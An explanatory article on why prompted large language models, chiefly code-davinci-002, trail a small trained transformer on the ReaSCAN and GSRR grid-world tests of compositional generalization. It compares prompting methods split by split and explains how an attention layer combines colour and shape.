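# Why in-context learning in large language models fails on unseen combinations of known components

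## What is being tested, and what do the prompting methods do?

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who has seen yellow circles and green squares can pick out a green circle on the first try, since the meaning of the phrase follows from the meanings of its two words. Human language depends on this ability because most sentences people hear are new combinations of words they already know. A neural network may answer nearly every question of the kind it was trained on and then fail on one that only recombines the same parts.

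Large language models (LLMs), networks that learn to predict text from very large collections of it, gave researchers another way to attempt the task. An LLM can often do a job from instructions or solved examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this in-context learning (ICL). *Can LLM Find the Green Circle?* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) tested ICL with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, on two benchmarks in which the model has to find an object in a small grid from a verbal description. On one of them, ReaSCAN, the best of the standard prompting methods averaged 73.4%, below the 82.2% of a small network that other researchers had trained on the task from scratch. OpenAI has since replaced code-davinci-002, and this result doesn't show whether its successors share the weakness.

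### What makes a combination new

Researchers measure compositional generalization with an out-of-distribution (OOD) split, a test set of combinations deliberately left out of the training data. The usual control is a random split, whose test cases are of the same kinds as the training cases. A network that does well on the random split and badly on the OOD split has learned the parts but cannot recombine them.

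Combinations can be new in different ways. The simplest is a new pair of attributes, as with the green circle. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) uses yellow and red squares to distinguish a new phrase for a familiar target from a target that is itself new. During training, the network often had to walk to yellow squares, but the commands called them only "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". The words "yellow square" first appeared together at test time. Red squares appeared in training only as background objects, so the network had never had to single one out under any name.

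A second kind of novelty is a new combination of familiar parts in one command. A network may have learned "the small red circle" and "the big blue square" from thousands of commands each, even though no training command contained both. Relations between objects can also be familiar separately but new together, such as being the same size as one object and inside another.

Test commands can also be new in their sentence structure. Many commands contain a relative clause, such as "that is in the same row as the blue circle", which identifies an object by its relation to another. A test command can have more of these clauses than any training command, or attach them differently, while containing only familiar words and word pairs. A procedure that goes through the objects and keeps those that match each adjective will find a green circle even when that combination is new, but it doesn't help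 decide which noun a clause belongs to.

### From SCAN to ReaSCAN

The grid-world benchmarks were developed from SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. SCAN pairs short commands with sequences of actions. A network that has learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should be able to work out "jump twice". SCAN has no simulated world, so "walk left" always translates into the same two actions.

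Ruis and colleagues added a grid world to SCAN and called the result grounded SCAN, or gSCAN. An agent stands in a grid, usually 6 by 6 cells, among objects that each have a colour (red, green, blue or yellow), a shape (circle, square or cylinder) and a size from 1 to 4. The network receives the grid as a table of symbols rather than a picture, along with a command such as "walk to the small red circle". It must produce the actions to carry out the command: walking, turning left or right, pushing, pulling or staying in place. Objects of size 3 and 4 count as heavy, and the agent has to push them twice to move them one cell. Exactly one object fits each command. If the command says "small", the grid always contains a larger object of the same shape, so the word helps identify the target. Its meaning depends on the other objects, so a circle of size 2 can be the small one in one grid and the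 big one in another.

The baseline network that Ruis and colleagues trained got 97.69% of random test cases right, but only 23.51% of those with a red square as the target. A year later Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, showed that a general-purpose transformer (the type of network behind LLMs) scored above 99% on five of the eight splits, including red squares, when attention could run in both directions between the words and the grid. The network still struggled mostly with how to move, such as heading south-west for the first time, and it could usually find the right object even when it failed on an adverb. Qiu and colleagues therefore extended gSCAN to make finding the object harder. In their extension, a command refers to an object by its position relative to another, as in "a blue square next to a red circle", and the grid contains decoys, such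 as a second blue square elsewhere. Later papers call this dataset of about 260,000 examples GSRR, for Grounded Spatial Relation Reasoning.

In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Kreiss and colleagues (2021) raised a different objection to gSCAN. They argued that its design is so constrained that a network can succeed without interpreting the commands compositionally, and can ignore many details of both the command and the grid. Their replacement keeps the 6 by 6 grid and adds relative clauses and a fourth shape, the box, which can contain other objects. A ReaSCAN command has a verb, a target description, up to two relative clauses in the training data, and sometimes an adverb such as "hesitantly". The training set has around half a million examples.

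ReaSCAN has seven out-of-distribution splits. The table follows their description in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022). The example commands imitate the benchmark's style but are not taken from it.

| Split | What the training data leave out | Example command |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The words "yellow square" in any command | walk to the yellow square |
| A2 | Red squares as targets, and the words "red square" | push the red square that is in the same row as the blue circle |
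| A3 | Cylinders described as "small" | pull the small cylinder |
| B1 | A small red circle and a big blue square in one command | walk to the small red circle that is in the same row as the big blue square |
| B2 | The relations "same size as" and "inside of" in one command | push the circle that is the same size as the green square and inside of the red box |
| C1 | Commands with three relative clauses | pull the yellow circle that is in the same row as the red square and in the same column as the small cylinder and inside of the green box |
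| C2 | A relative clause inside another relative clause | walk to the yellow circle that is in the same row as the red square that is in the same column as the blue cylinder |

The A splits test new attribute pairs, the B splits new co-occurrences, and the C splits new sentence structures. In the C2 example, the blue cylinder identifies the red square, which in turn identifies the yellow circle. If the second "that is" were replaced with "and", the cylinder would describe the circle directly. Training commands with two clauses always use "and", so Sikarwar and colleagues consider the split unfair to networks trained on them.

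Zhang and colleagues used 500 test cases from each split. They added three ReaSCAN test sets, P1 to P3, in which the number of relative clauses grows but no new combinations are required. These sets separate a question's length from its novelty, which the C splits mix together.

GSRR has six splits, S1 to S6. S1 is a random split with nothing left out. The others leave out red squares in any role (S2), green squares together with blue circles (S3), yellow squares as targets (S4), targets north of the object that locates them (S5) and targets south-west of that object (S6). None of the splits involves a new sentence structure, so GSRR tests only new pairings and new positions.

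### Finding the object and walking to it

Every task in this family requires target identification, which means finding the one object the command describes, and navigation, which means producing the actions that get the agent there and do what the verb requires. A wrong final answer could come from either part, so it matters which one trained networks get wrong.

Sikarwar and colleagues checked this on ReaSCAN with their own transformer, GroCoT. They froze the trained network and fitted one simple layer on top of it to choose the target's cell out of the 36. The layer was right in 78.5% of cases on average over the seven splits. When the full network had produced wrong actions, the layer usually chose the wrong target too, with an error overlap of 88.3%. In a second experiment, they added the number of the target's cell to the end of each command and trained the network again. It then produced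 the correct actions in 99.9% of cases on every split, including C2. The second experiment is the stronger evidence because removing the need to find the target also removed nearly all the errors.

The result does not hold for the whole family of benchmarks. On gSCAN, the same network still scored zero on targets to the south-west of the agent after being told exactly where the target was, and zero on "cautiously" after a single training example of the word. Those splits test movement, but ReaSCAN's seven do not, so Zhang and colleagues left navigation out of their test of LLMs. The LLM only had to identify the target, and a fixed routine generated the walk.

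Their measure is exact match, the share of test cases in which the whole answer is correct, with no partial credit. A network that generates actions, as in gSCAN, must get the entire sequence right, so an agent that stops one cell short, or pushes a heavy square once instead of twice, fails that case. The prompted LLM only has to name the right object, because the walk is handled for it. For gSCAN, Ruis and colleagues calculated that an agent that picked an object at random and then walked correctly would succeed one time in two when the command said only "the square", and one time in twelve when it said "the small red square". A low score can therefore be close to chance, or some way above it, depending on how many objects the command leaves as candidates.

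### Four ways to prompt

The term in-context learning spread with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), describes a setting where the model receives an instruction in ordinary language, some demonstrations (solved examples in the prompt), or both, and continues the text without any update to its weights. The setting is zero-shot with no demonstrations, one-shot with one, and few-shot with more, typically 10 to 100.

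The definition of in-context learning (ICL) does not require a model to learn anything new. Brown and colleagues explicitly left open whether the model learns a new task from its prompt or recognizes one it has already seen in training. Usage has since drifted, and according to *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, practitioners often use "ICL" to mean that the model appears to learn something new. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the term through demonstrations and adds that zero-shot prompting involves no learning in the traditional sense, whereas Zhang and colleagues count zero-shot prompting as ICL, in line with the broad definition. Whether models learn or recognize tasks matters for compositional generalization because recognizing a familiar task and combining familiar parts in a new way could well be different abilities.

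A small case makes the four methods concrete. Zhang and colleagues describe the grid to the model as text, by attributes and values, but they print none of their prompts, so what follows is an illustration. Take a grid of 4 by 4 cells with six objects:

```
green circle, size 2, row 1, column 1
yellow circle, size 2, row 1, column 2
green square, size 1, row 1, column 3
blue square, size 3, row 1, column 4
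green circle, size 2, row 3, column 2
red square, size 4, row 3, column 4
```

The command is "walk to the green circle that is in the same row as the blue square", and the correct target is in row 1, column 1. Without "green", the yellow circle would also fit, and without "circle", the green square would. Ignoring the relative clause leaves two green circles, so a guess would be right half the time. Ignoring "blue" also leaves both, because there is a red square in row 3. Suppose green circles are the held-out combination, so no demonstration may contain one.

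Under zero-shot prompting, the model gets an explanation of the task, the list of objects and the command. It replies with a location, which should be "row 1, column 1". The model has to learn everything about the task from the explanation, including the answer format and the fact that "small" is relative. Brown and colleagues noted that this setting can be unfairly hard, since even a person may not know which format to use without an example.

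Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the same input. Zhang and colleagues used five from the training set, each with a question and its answer but no reasoning steps. One might be a different grid with the command "walk to the yellow circle that is in the same row as the red cylinder", followed by "row 2, column 3". Another might ask for a green square. The model then sees the new grid and command, and again answers with only a location. The examples show the format, the conventions, and each part of "green circle" separately, but not how to get from the command to the cell.

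Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting fills that in. The method comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, who wrote out the intermediate steps in each demonstration, between the question and the answer. A model that imitates such demonstrations would produce something like this for the green circle:

> The blue square is in row 1, column 4. The green circles are in row 1, column 1 and in row 3, column 2. Only the circle in row 1, column 1 shares a row with the blue square. The answer is row 1, column 1.

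When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning in their demonstrations to after the answer, the models did about as well on maths word problems as with demonstrations that had no reasoning. The steps seem to help because the model can use them when it writes the answer, but it can use wrong steps in the same way.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used a variant without demonstrations in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They placed the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer, which raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Zhang and colleagues cite that paper for their zero-shot condition but say only that the condition has no demonstrations. It is unclear whether their prompt included the sentence, which could make a large difference, judging by Kojima and colleagues' results.

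Program-of-thought (PoT) prompting hands part of the work to a computer. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had the model write its reasoning as a Python program, which an interpreter then ran to get the answer. Their reason was arithmetic. If a model gets each addition right nine times in ten, they pointed out, a chain of fifty additions will come out right less than 1% of the time, whereas a loop of a few lines runs without error. On eight datasets of maths and finance questions PoT beat CoT by about 12% on average, with code-davinci-002 as the main model, the same one that Zhang and colleagues later used. In the grid the model would write something like this:

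```python
squares = [o for o in objects
           if o.colour == "blue" and o.shape == "square"]
circles = [o for o in objects
           if o.colour == "green" and o.shape == "circle"]
answer = [c for c in circles
          if any(c.row == s.row for s in squares)]
```

Here `objects` holds the six objects of the grid. The interpreter goes through them and returns the circle in row 1, column 1. It will never put a yellow circle in the list of green ones, a mistake a model can make when writing a chain of thought. But the interpreter does not check whether the program is the right one. The model still has to read the command, decide that the row condition applies to the circle and not to the square, and write the program in one pass. For a command of the C2 type, the program would need an extra line to pick the right red square first, and if none of the demonstrations has a clause inside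 a clause, the model has to work out that line without an example.

Zhang and colleagues gave three demonstrations each for CoT and PoT but five for few-shot prompting, because worked solutions take up space and the prompts had to fit within 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The methods therefore differ in the number of examples as well as their form.

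## How did prompting score on the grid-world tests, split by split?

In the test that Zhang and colleagues ran on code-davinci-002, zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting each got fewer than three in ten ReaSCAN cases right on average. Program-of-thought (PoT) prompting did far better, but its 73.4% is an average over very uneven results. PoT was slightly ahead of GroCoT, the trained network that averaged 82.2%, on two of the seven splits, and on another it got 24 cases right out of 500. (GroCoT is short for Grounded Compositional Transformer, and the name has nothing to do with chain-of-thought.)

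### How the model received the grid

Zhang and colleagues' conference poster shows the grid written out as a list, with entries such as "obj_0: (column=0, row=2, shape=box, color=green, size=3)". The model answered with a label such as "obj_1", and a fixed routine handled the navigation. To choose the label, the model had to match the words of the command to the words in the list and compare sizes and positions. It did not need visual perception, because colours and shapes were given as words.

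The 2,048-token cap, which left room for only three examples in the CoT and PoT prompts, was below the model's own limit. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists a maximum request of 8,001 tokens for the code-davinci-002 it hosted, so several more worked examples would probably have fit. Zhang and colleagues don't say why they stayed so far below that, how they picked the examples, or whether they used the same ones for every split.

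Each split has 500 test cases and a single score, with no spread over repeated runs or different sets of examples. Sampling error alone is around four points either way for a score near 50% and two points for a score near 95%. Each prompt has only three examples, and a different three might well have changed the scores by more than that.

Nobody can now repeat the experiment on the same model, code-davinci-002, through OpenAI's or Microsoft's public service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists two shutdown dates for it, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, the second a few weeks after the paper came out. Microsoft set 14 June 2024 for its own copies. The replacement that OpenAI recommended, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had a shutdown date of 28 September 2026. The scores below describe one model of the GPT-3.5 generation, as prompted in 2023. On a different grid test, *Compositional–ARC* (2025), GPT-4o,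 o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored lower than a small trained network.

### Scores on the held-out splits

The table gives exact match in per cent. The GroCoT scores are the published figures from Sikarwar and colleagues, which are averages over three training runs and are based on the whole action sequence. GroCoT's GSRR average leaves out the random split S1, but the prompting averages include it.

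| Split | What is new in the test cases | Zero-shot | Few-shot | CoT | PoT | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | the words "yellow square" | 31.0 | 34.8 | 40.0 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| A2 | red squares as targets | 24.2 | 25.2 | 30.2 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| A3 | "small" applied to cylinders | 28.0 | 28.6 | 40.2 | 96.2 | 98.9 |
| B1 | small red circle with big blue square | 20.2 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 77.8 | 93.9 |
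| B2 | "same size as" with "inside of" | 19.8 | 33.8 | 31.8 | 65.4 | 86.0 |
| C1 | three relative clauses | 13.6 | 19.6 | 16.0 | 79.6 | 76.3 |
| C2 | a relative clause inside another | 20.2 | 20.6 | 15.6 | 4.8 | 27.3 |
| **ReaSCAN average** | | 22.4 | 26.7 | 28.4 | 73.4 | 82.2 |
| S1 | nothing (random split) | 26.8 | 39.0 | 37.2 | 91.0 | 99.9 |
| S2 | red squares in any role | 26.8 | 42.0 | 31.6 | 93.6 | 98.6 |
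| S3 | green squares with blue circles | 29.0 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 91.2 | 99.9 |
| S4 | yellow squares as targets | 29.0 | 39.4 | 35.8 | 89.2 | 99.7 |
| S5 | targets north of the other object | 24.0 | 34.4 | 42.8 | 61.8 | 99.5 |
| S6 | targets south-west of the other object | 26.6 | 31.2 | 28.8 | 84.7 | 96.5 |
| **GSRR average** | | 27.0 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 85.3 | 98.8 |

PoT trails GroCoT by 8.8 points on ReaSCAN, and nearly all of the gap comes from C2, B2 and B1. The two are about level on the other four splits. PoT's lead on A2, 93.8 to 93.1, is three or four cases in 500. Its lead on C1, 79.6 to 76.3, is larger, but another sample of 500 cases could still reverse it. Matching GroCoT on C1 is still impressive, because GroCoT trained on around half a million examples and PoT's prompt contained three. On C1, a program can handle the third relative clause by adding one more filter of the kind it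 already has.

PoT also beat the three older trained networks that Zhang and colleagues list, which averaged 40.4%, 60.5% and 69.9% on ReaSCAN. The last of these is the transformer from Qiu and colleagues. So the finding that a small trained network outperforms prompting on ReaSCAN depends on GroCoT, which dates from 2022. PoT would have come first against the networks of a year earlier. The other three prompting methods averaged less than even the weakest trained network.

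Without a program, adding written reasoning barely improved the model's answers. CoT and few-shot prompting scored within two points of each other overall on both benchmarks. CoT scored almost twelve points higher on A3 but lower on B2, C1 and C2. The B2 difference is only ten cases and could easily be chance, while the five-point difference on C2 is less likely to be. CoT did clearly worse on GSRR's S2, with 31.6% against 42.0% for few-shot prompting. The CoT prompts had two fewer examples, which may explain some of the difference.

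### Where the programs went wrong

Apart from C2, PoT's weakest splits are B2 and S5. This is odd, because few-shot prompting had its second-best ReaSCAN score on B2 and CoT had its best GSRR score on S5. PoT's low scores there probably have to do with turning the command into code.

One guess is that both splits depend on a relation that a program has to define exactly. To check whether an object is inside a box, the program must treat the listed position as the box's upper-left corner, and a box of size 3 as covering three rows and three columns. To check "north of", it must use the right direction for row numbers, which could increase towards the top of the grid or the bottom. An answer in words can leave these details out, but a program with the comparison reversed will return the wrong object every time. The three examples in the prompt may not have included the relation at all. On S5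 they can't have included "north of" on its own, because the training data leave it out, although they do include north-east and north-west. Zhang and colleagues don't publish the programs that failed, so this remains a guess.

The poster prints a fragment of one faulty program, which looks for a small object by keeping everything with a size below 2. Zhang and colleagues call this a code logic error, as opposed to the matching errors they found in CoT. Since "small" is relative in ReaSCAN, a fixed threshold will sometimes exclude the right object. Commands in B1 contain both "small" and "big", so the mistake can occur twice, which may partly explain why PoT dropped to 77.8% there. But A3 also depends on "small", and PoT scored 96.2% on it.

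On C2, PoT scored 4.8%, the lowest figure in the table and far below the 20.2% that the same model got with no examples. This is probably also worse than guessing, since the script that generates *ReaSCAN* puts up to 13 objects in a grid, and picking one of 13 at random succeeds about 8% of the time. Programs that were merely unreliable should have found the target at least that often, so the low score suggests that most of them made the same kind of mistake, either returning an object that met the wrong conditions or finding no object at all.

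GroCoT also did badly on C2, scoring 27.3%. Sikarwar and colleagues objected that the training commands for this split never show a clause inside a clause. The same objection applies to PoT, because the three examples in its prompt came from the same training data.

### Longer commands with nothing new in them

Zhang and colleagues' scores on the P1 to P3 test sets show how longer commands affect each method when the commands contain nothing new. In P3, "and" joins the two relative clauses.

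| Test set | Relative clauses | Zero-shot | Few-shot | CoT | PoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 95.8 | 100 |
| P2 | 1 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 43.8 | 98.4 |
| P3 | 2 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 97.8 |

A single relative clause took more than half of the score away from each method that answers in words. CoT, which was nearly perfect on P1, finished slightly behind zero-shot prompting on P3. PoT lost about two points over the same range. That puts it level with a trained network or a little ahead: GCN-LSTM, the one with the 60.5% average on ReaSCAN, got 99.4%, 97.7% and 95.9% on the corrected versions of these sets, according to *ReaSCAN*. (The first versions may have contained some cases copied from the training data. Zhang and colleagues don't say which version they used, but the overlap would matter far less to a model that hadn't trained on the set.)

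An earlier and much smaller trial is consistent with the P1 result. Sikarwar and colleagues gave Codex, the OpenAI family that includes code-davinci-002, a prompt with 30 solved examples and asked it to locate an object on a 3 by 3 grid by colour and shape. Codex got 19 out of 20 right, and GPT-3 got 13.

An example from the two-clause set in *ReaSCAN* shows why a relative clause makes the task so much harder. The target is a big green object that is inside a red box and in the same row as a blue cylinder. Of the 13 objects on the grid, three are green and of size 4: a cylinder in row 3, another cylinder in row 2 and a circle in row 0. The circle shares its row with a blue cylinder but is not in a red box. The cylinder in row 2 is in a red box, but there is no blue cylinder in its row. Only the cylinder in row 3 meets both conditions.

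In this grid, guessing among all the objects is right 8% of the time. Guessing among the three big green objects is right a third of the time, and also applying one of the two clauses raises that to half. Across P3, the three methods that answer in words scored between 19% and 22%. We can't infer the chance level for 500 cases from one grid, but scores this low suggest that the model got very little out of the relative clauses when it answered in words.

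### How much of the loss comes from novelty?

The P1 to P3 results also affect how to interpret the A splits. CoT got 95.8% on P1 but only 40.0% on A1, where the one new thing is the phrase "yellow square". The new phrase may not explain the difference, because A1 commands may well contain relative clauses too, as most ReaSCAN commands do. In the corrected random test set, 16% of commands have no relative clause, 37% have one and 47% have two.

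If A1 has the same mix, CoT's scores on P1, P2 and P3 predict 40.3% for a split with nothing new in it, and CoT scored 40.0% on A1. The same calculation predicts 32.3% for zero-shot prompting (actual score 31.0%), 35.1% for few-shot prompting (34.8%) and 98.4% for PoT (96.2%). Zhang and colleagues don't make this calculation, and the mix is an assumption. The fit is worse on A2, where CoT scored ten points below the prediction. Still, the new phrase in A1 seems to have barely lowered the model's score under any of the four methods, and the relative clauses account for almost all of the loss.

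GSRR allows a check that doesn't need this assumption, because S1 is a random split of the same benchmark. PoT scored 91.0% on S1, and 93.6%, 91.2% and 89.2% on S2, S3 and S4, which each leave out some combination of colour and shape. These differences are within sampling error, so PoT was already eight or nine points behind GroCoT on S1, where nothing was held out. CoT shows no consistent penalty either, with 37.2% on S1 and between 28.8% and 42.8% on the other splits. A held-out combination seems to have hurt PoT only on S5 and, to a lesser extent, S6, both of which involve directions.

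Holding out "red square" might not make the task harder for an LLM, because the phrase must have occurred many times in its training text. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating P1 to P3 with random letters instead of ordinary words, and they report a similar trend. For trained networks the held-out phrase is new, and older networks did worse because of it. The network with the lowest ReaSCAN average scored 86.5% on S1 and 5.5% on S4.

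### Three explanations from Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues offer one explanation for each of the two methods' failures and a third for why it is hard to help the model with tools. Their experiments are consistent with all three explanations but don't test any of them against an alternative.

They blame CoT's failures on errors that accumulate over a long chain of steps. When the model lists the red squares, it sometimes includes a green one, and every later step then works from a wrong list. The scores on P1 to P3 roughly fit this explanation. CoT kept 46% of its score when the first clause was added and 43% of the remainder when the second was added, as expected if each clause has its own independent chance of going wrong.

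Two things in the same table count against this account. Few-shot prompting fell nearly as steeply, from 78.0% to 33.6% to 22.0%, even though the model writes no intermediate steps there that could pass on an error. And the example of a green square among the red ones is a mistake in matching colour and shape, which P1 commands also require, and CoT got 95.8% of those right. A clause adds a second object to find and a relation to check, so the model could equally be failing to work out what the clause describes.

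Zhang and colleagues think PoT struggles because the model has to do all its reasoning in a single generation, so the details distract it from the structure of the sentence. They cite PoT's collapse on C2 as evidence. In *NeSyCoCo*, Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi (2024) similarly consider nested expressions hard for LLMs, so they give Llama-3.1 70B a grammatical analysis of the sentence to help it write its programs.

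But the model also wrote its programs in one pass for P3 and C1, where PoT got 97.8% and 79.6%. P3 commands have as many relative clauses as C2 commands and almost the same words, and differ only in how the clauses are nested. If writing everything at once were the problem, it should have shown up on C1, which has three clauses, before it showed up on C2. The simplest rival explanation is that the prompt never showed the model how to write a program for a nested clause, so the model copied the pattern it had seen. Zhang and colleagues got 95.8% on C2 with their own method, which gives the model ready-made functions, but its prompts also spell out which clause belongs to which object, so the method changes two things at once.

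On the ready-made functions, Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably write one function that answers a whole complex question, because the logic is too intricate. Fully automatic generation failed validation in all five attempts, while functions for smaller sub-questions, written with some human feedback, passed in all five. Five attempts are few, and the human feedback could explain the difference as easily as the smaller questions could.

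## How does a model with a few million parameters find an unseen combination?

GroCoT, the trained network that beat every prompting method on the ReaSCAN average, has 4.5 million parameters, or weights, against GPT-3's 175 billion. Sikarwar and colleagues trained it from scratch, so it started with no English. It can find a red square even though no red square was ever the target in training. It appears to compare each object with "red" and "square" separately and add up the matches, which works for any pairing of a known colour with a known shape. This doesn't help when a command requires a new sequence of movements, and GroCoT often scores zero on those commands.

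### How GroCoT reads a command and a grid

GroCoT turns every word of the command and every cell of the grid into a token, here a list of 128 numbers. Its central operation is attention. For each token, an attention layer scores how well the other tokens match it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix in information from the other tokens.

Sikarwar and colleagues started from the transformer that Qiu and colleagues had built for gSCAN and changed three things. The older network first scanned the grid through small windows, which makes it hard to relate distant cells, as a phrase like "in the same row as" can require. Their model, GroCoT, instead gives each of the 36 cells its own token, which combines the colour, shape and size of whatever is in the cell with an encoding of the cell's row and column. Two cells in the same row therefore share part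 of their encoding, however far apart they are.

The older network processed the command and the grid using only cross-attention, in which words attend to cells and cells to words. Sikarwar and colleagues also put self-attention layers, in which words attend to words and cells to cells, between the cross-attention layers, so that the network could work out the structure of each input before exchanging information between them. In "the red square that is in the same row as the blue circle", self-attention could tie "red" to "square" and "blue" to "circle" before either pair is matched to the grid. After six rounds of self-attention and cross-attention, a six-layer decoder produces the actions one at a time.

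The last change repairs a flaw in how ReaSCAN encodes boxes. When an object sits in the top-left corner of a box, the dataset encodes the shared cell as the sum of the two objects' codes. A red box with a blue circle in its corner and a blue box with a red circle in its corner can therefore give the same sum. GroCoT stores the box's colour and size separately.

The ReaSCAN version trained on about 500,000 examples, 100 times each. The GSRR version has half as many layers for reading the command and the grid, 3 million parameters and about 250,000 training examples. Sikarwar and colleagues picked the best version of each network using a validation set that contained a few examples from each held-out split, which may have raised the scores slightly.

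### What each change added

Sikarwar and colleagues trained versions of the network with some of the changes left out to see what the changes contributed. The table gives the percentage of exact matches on ReaSCAN, averaged over all seven splits and for four of them individually.

| Changes to the older network | Average | A2 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 75.9 | 25.5 |
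| Cell tokens | 70.7 | 75.2 | 57.9 | 71.7 | 21.9 |
| Self-attention | 77.7 | 87.6 | 67.7 | 79.3 | 22.3 |
| Box encoding | 73.6 | 70.7 | 66.4 | 76.7 | 26.3 |
| Cell tokens and self-attention | 79.0 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 26.9 |
| All three | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.0 | 76.3 | 27.3 |

Self-attention accounted for most of the gain, adding almost eight points on its own. Its exact arrangement seems to matter less, since a version with the original transformer's plain self-attention averaged 80.8%. The box encoding helped most on B2, which makes sense because every B2 command contains "inside of". Most of the overall improvement came on red squares (A2) and on B2, while C1 and C2, the two splits with new sentence structures, barely improved. So the changes made the network better at identifying the object that fits a description, but not at handling longer or differently structured sentences.

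A successor to GroCoT, described in *Syntax-Guided Transformers* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2023), did improve on longer sentences. It runs each command through a grammatical parser and lets each word attend only to the words the parser linked to it. It also reuses the same weights in every encoder layer, which cuts the network to 1.9 million parameters. It scored 92.6% on C1, against GroCoT's 76.3%, and 85.2% on average. Neither change alone raised C1, which was 75.3% with only the parser and 66.3% with only the shared weights. C2 didn't improve even with both changes.

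The two experiments described earlier showed that most of GroCoT's remaining errors are errors in finding the target. The accuracy of the simple layer that read the target's cell off the frozen network also closely follows the full network's accuracy across splits, from 96.4% on A1 to 27.7% on C2. The full network beat the layer on C1 and on A2, where it scored 93.1% against the layer's 85.7%. The layer probably misses some of what the network has computed, and the decoder may do part of the work of finding the target.

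### One attention layer that combines colour and shape

GroCoT is too complicated for anyone to trace how it finds an object, so Sikarwar and colleagues built a smaller task called RefEx. In its simplest version, the command is a colour and a shape, such as "red cylinder", and the network has to pick the matching cell from a grid of 36. The task has three colours and three shapes, and the network trained on 90,000 examples. The network's only trainable part is one attention layer with one head, which makes a single set of comparisons. It got 100% on the random test cases and on red circles, although no training grid had contained a red circle, not even in the background.

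A network this small allows a complete account of its arithmetic. Each cell *i* starts with a fixed list of numbers, x_i, which has a 1 in the slot for the object's colour, a 1 in the slot for its shape and zeros everywhere else. The attention layer then updates it:

```
r_i = x_i + W · Σ_j α_ij v_j
```

Here j runs over all 38 tokens (two words and 36 cells), α_ij is the weight that cell i gives to token j, v_j is the information token j passes on, and W is a learned matrix. The cell's score, L_i, is the sum of all the numbers in r_i, and the network chooses the cell with the highest score. The numbers in x_i add up to 2. In the other term, each token contributes its weight times a single number, s_j, which is the sum of the entries of W·v_j. This gives

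```
L_i = 2 + Σ_j α_ij s_j
```

Sikarwar and colleagues found that in the trained network the terms for the 36 cells are close to zero, because either the weight or s_j is very small. Only the words of the command are left:

```
L_i ≈ 2 + Σ_j α_ij s_j      (j = the command words only)
```

The weights α_ij come from softmax. The layer computes a match value between cell i and each token, raises e to that power, and divides by the total over all 38 tokens. Sikarwar and colleagues show the learned match values only as shaded charts, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the match value is 3 when a word describes the object in the cell and 0 for every other pair of tokens. Before the division, a matching word then gets e³, or about 20, and every other token gets 1. Suppose s_j is 20 for each word and 0 for each cell.

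In the command "red cylinder", both words match the red cylinder. The total is 20 + 20 + 36 = 76, so each word gets a weight of 20/76, or 0.263, and the score is 2 + 20 × 0.263 + 20 × 0.263 = 12.5. Only one word matches the blue cylinder, so its total is 20 + 1 + 36 = 57. The scores for the other two objects are calculated the same way.

| Object in the cell | Weight on "red" | Weight on "cylinder" | Score L_i |
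|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 0.263 | 0.263 | 12.5 |
| Blue cylinder | 0.018 | 0.351 | 9.4 |
| Red circle | 0.351 | 0.018 | 9.4 |
| Green square | 0.026 | 0.026 | 3.1 |

The red cylinder scores highest because its score includes two large terms, while the scores of the blue cylinder and the red circle include one each. A second softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the other 32 cells score about the same as the green square, the red cylinder gets a probability of 92%.

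The match value must not be too high. If it were 10 instead of 3, a single matching word would take up nearly all of a cell's attention, so a second match would add almost nothing. The red cylinder would then score less than 0.02 higher than the blue one. The method works in this example because the 36 cells take up part of the attention even though they contribute nothing to the score.

Sikarwar and colleagues checked their account by setting the match values by hand, following the pattern they had seen in the trained network. The hand-made version got every split right. This is strong evidence that a transformer can solve the task this way, but weaker evidence about GroCoT, which has many more layers and a harder task.

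### Why a new pair needs no new machinery

The match value between a cell and a word is a sum. The red cylinder's match with "red" is its colour's contribution plus its shape's contribution, because the layer only multiplies and adds the numbers in x_i before comparing them. With three colours, three shapes and six words, the network has to learn 36 contributions, one for each pairing of a property with a word. All nine possible objects get their match values from these 36.

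This explains the perfect score on red circles. The network can learn what "red" contributes from red squares and red cylinders, and what "circle" contributes from green and blue circles, so it has nothing left to learn about red circles. A network that stored a separate entry for each of the nine objects would have no entry for the red circle. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more general reason why attention suits such tasks. Attention adds up its inputs, and a sum doesn't depend on their order, so a new combination is more likely to give the next part of the network an input that already occurred in training.

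The grid also helps because it gives the network colour and shape already separated. Given a photograph, the network would have to separate them itself, and Sikarwar and colleagues name this as a limitation of their results.

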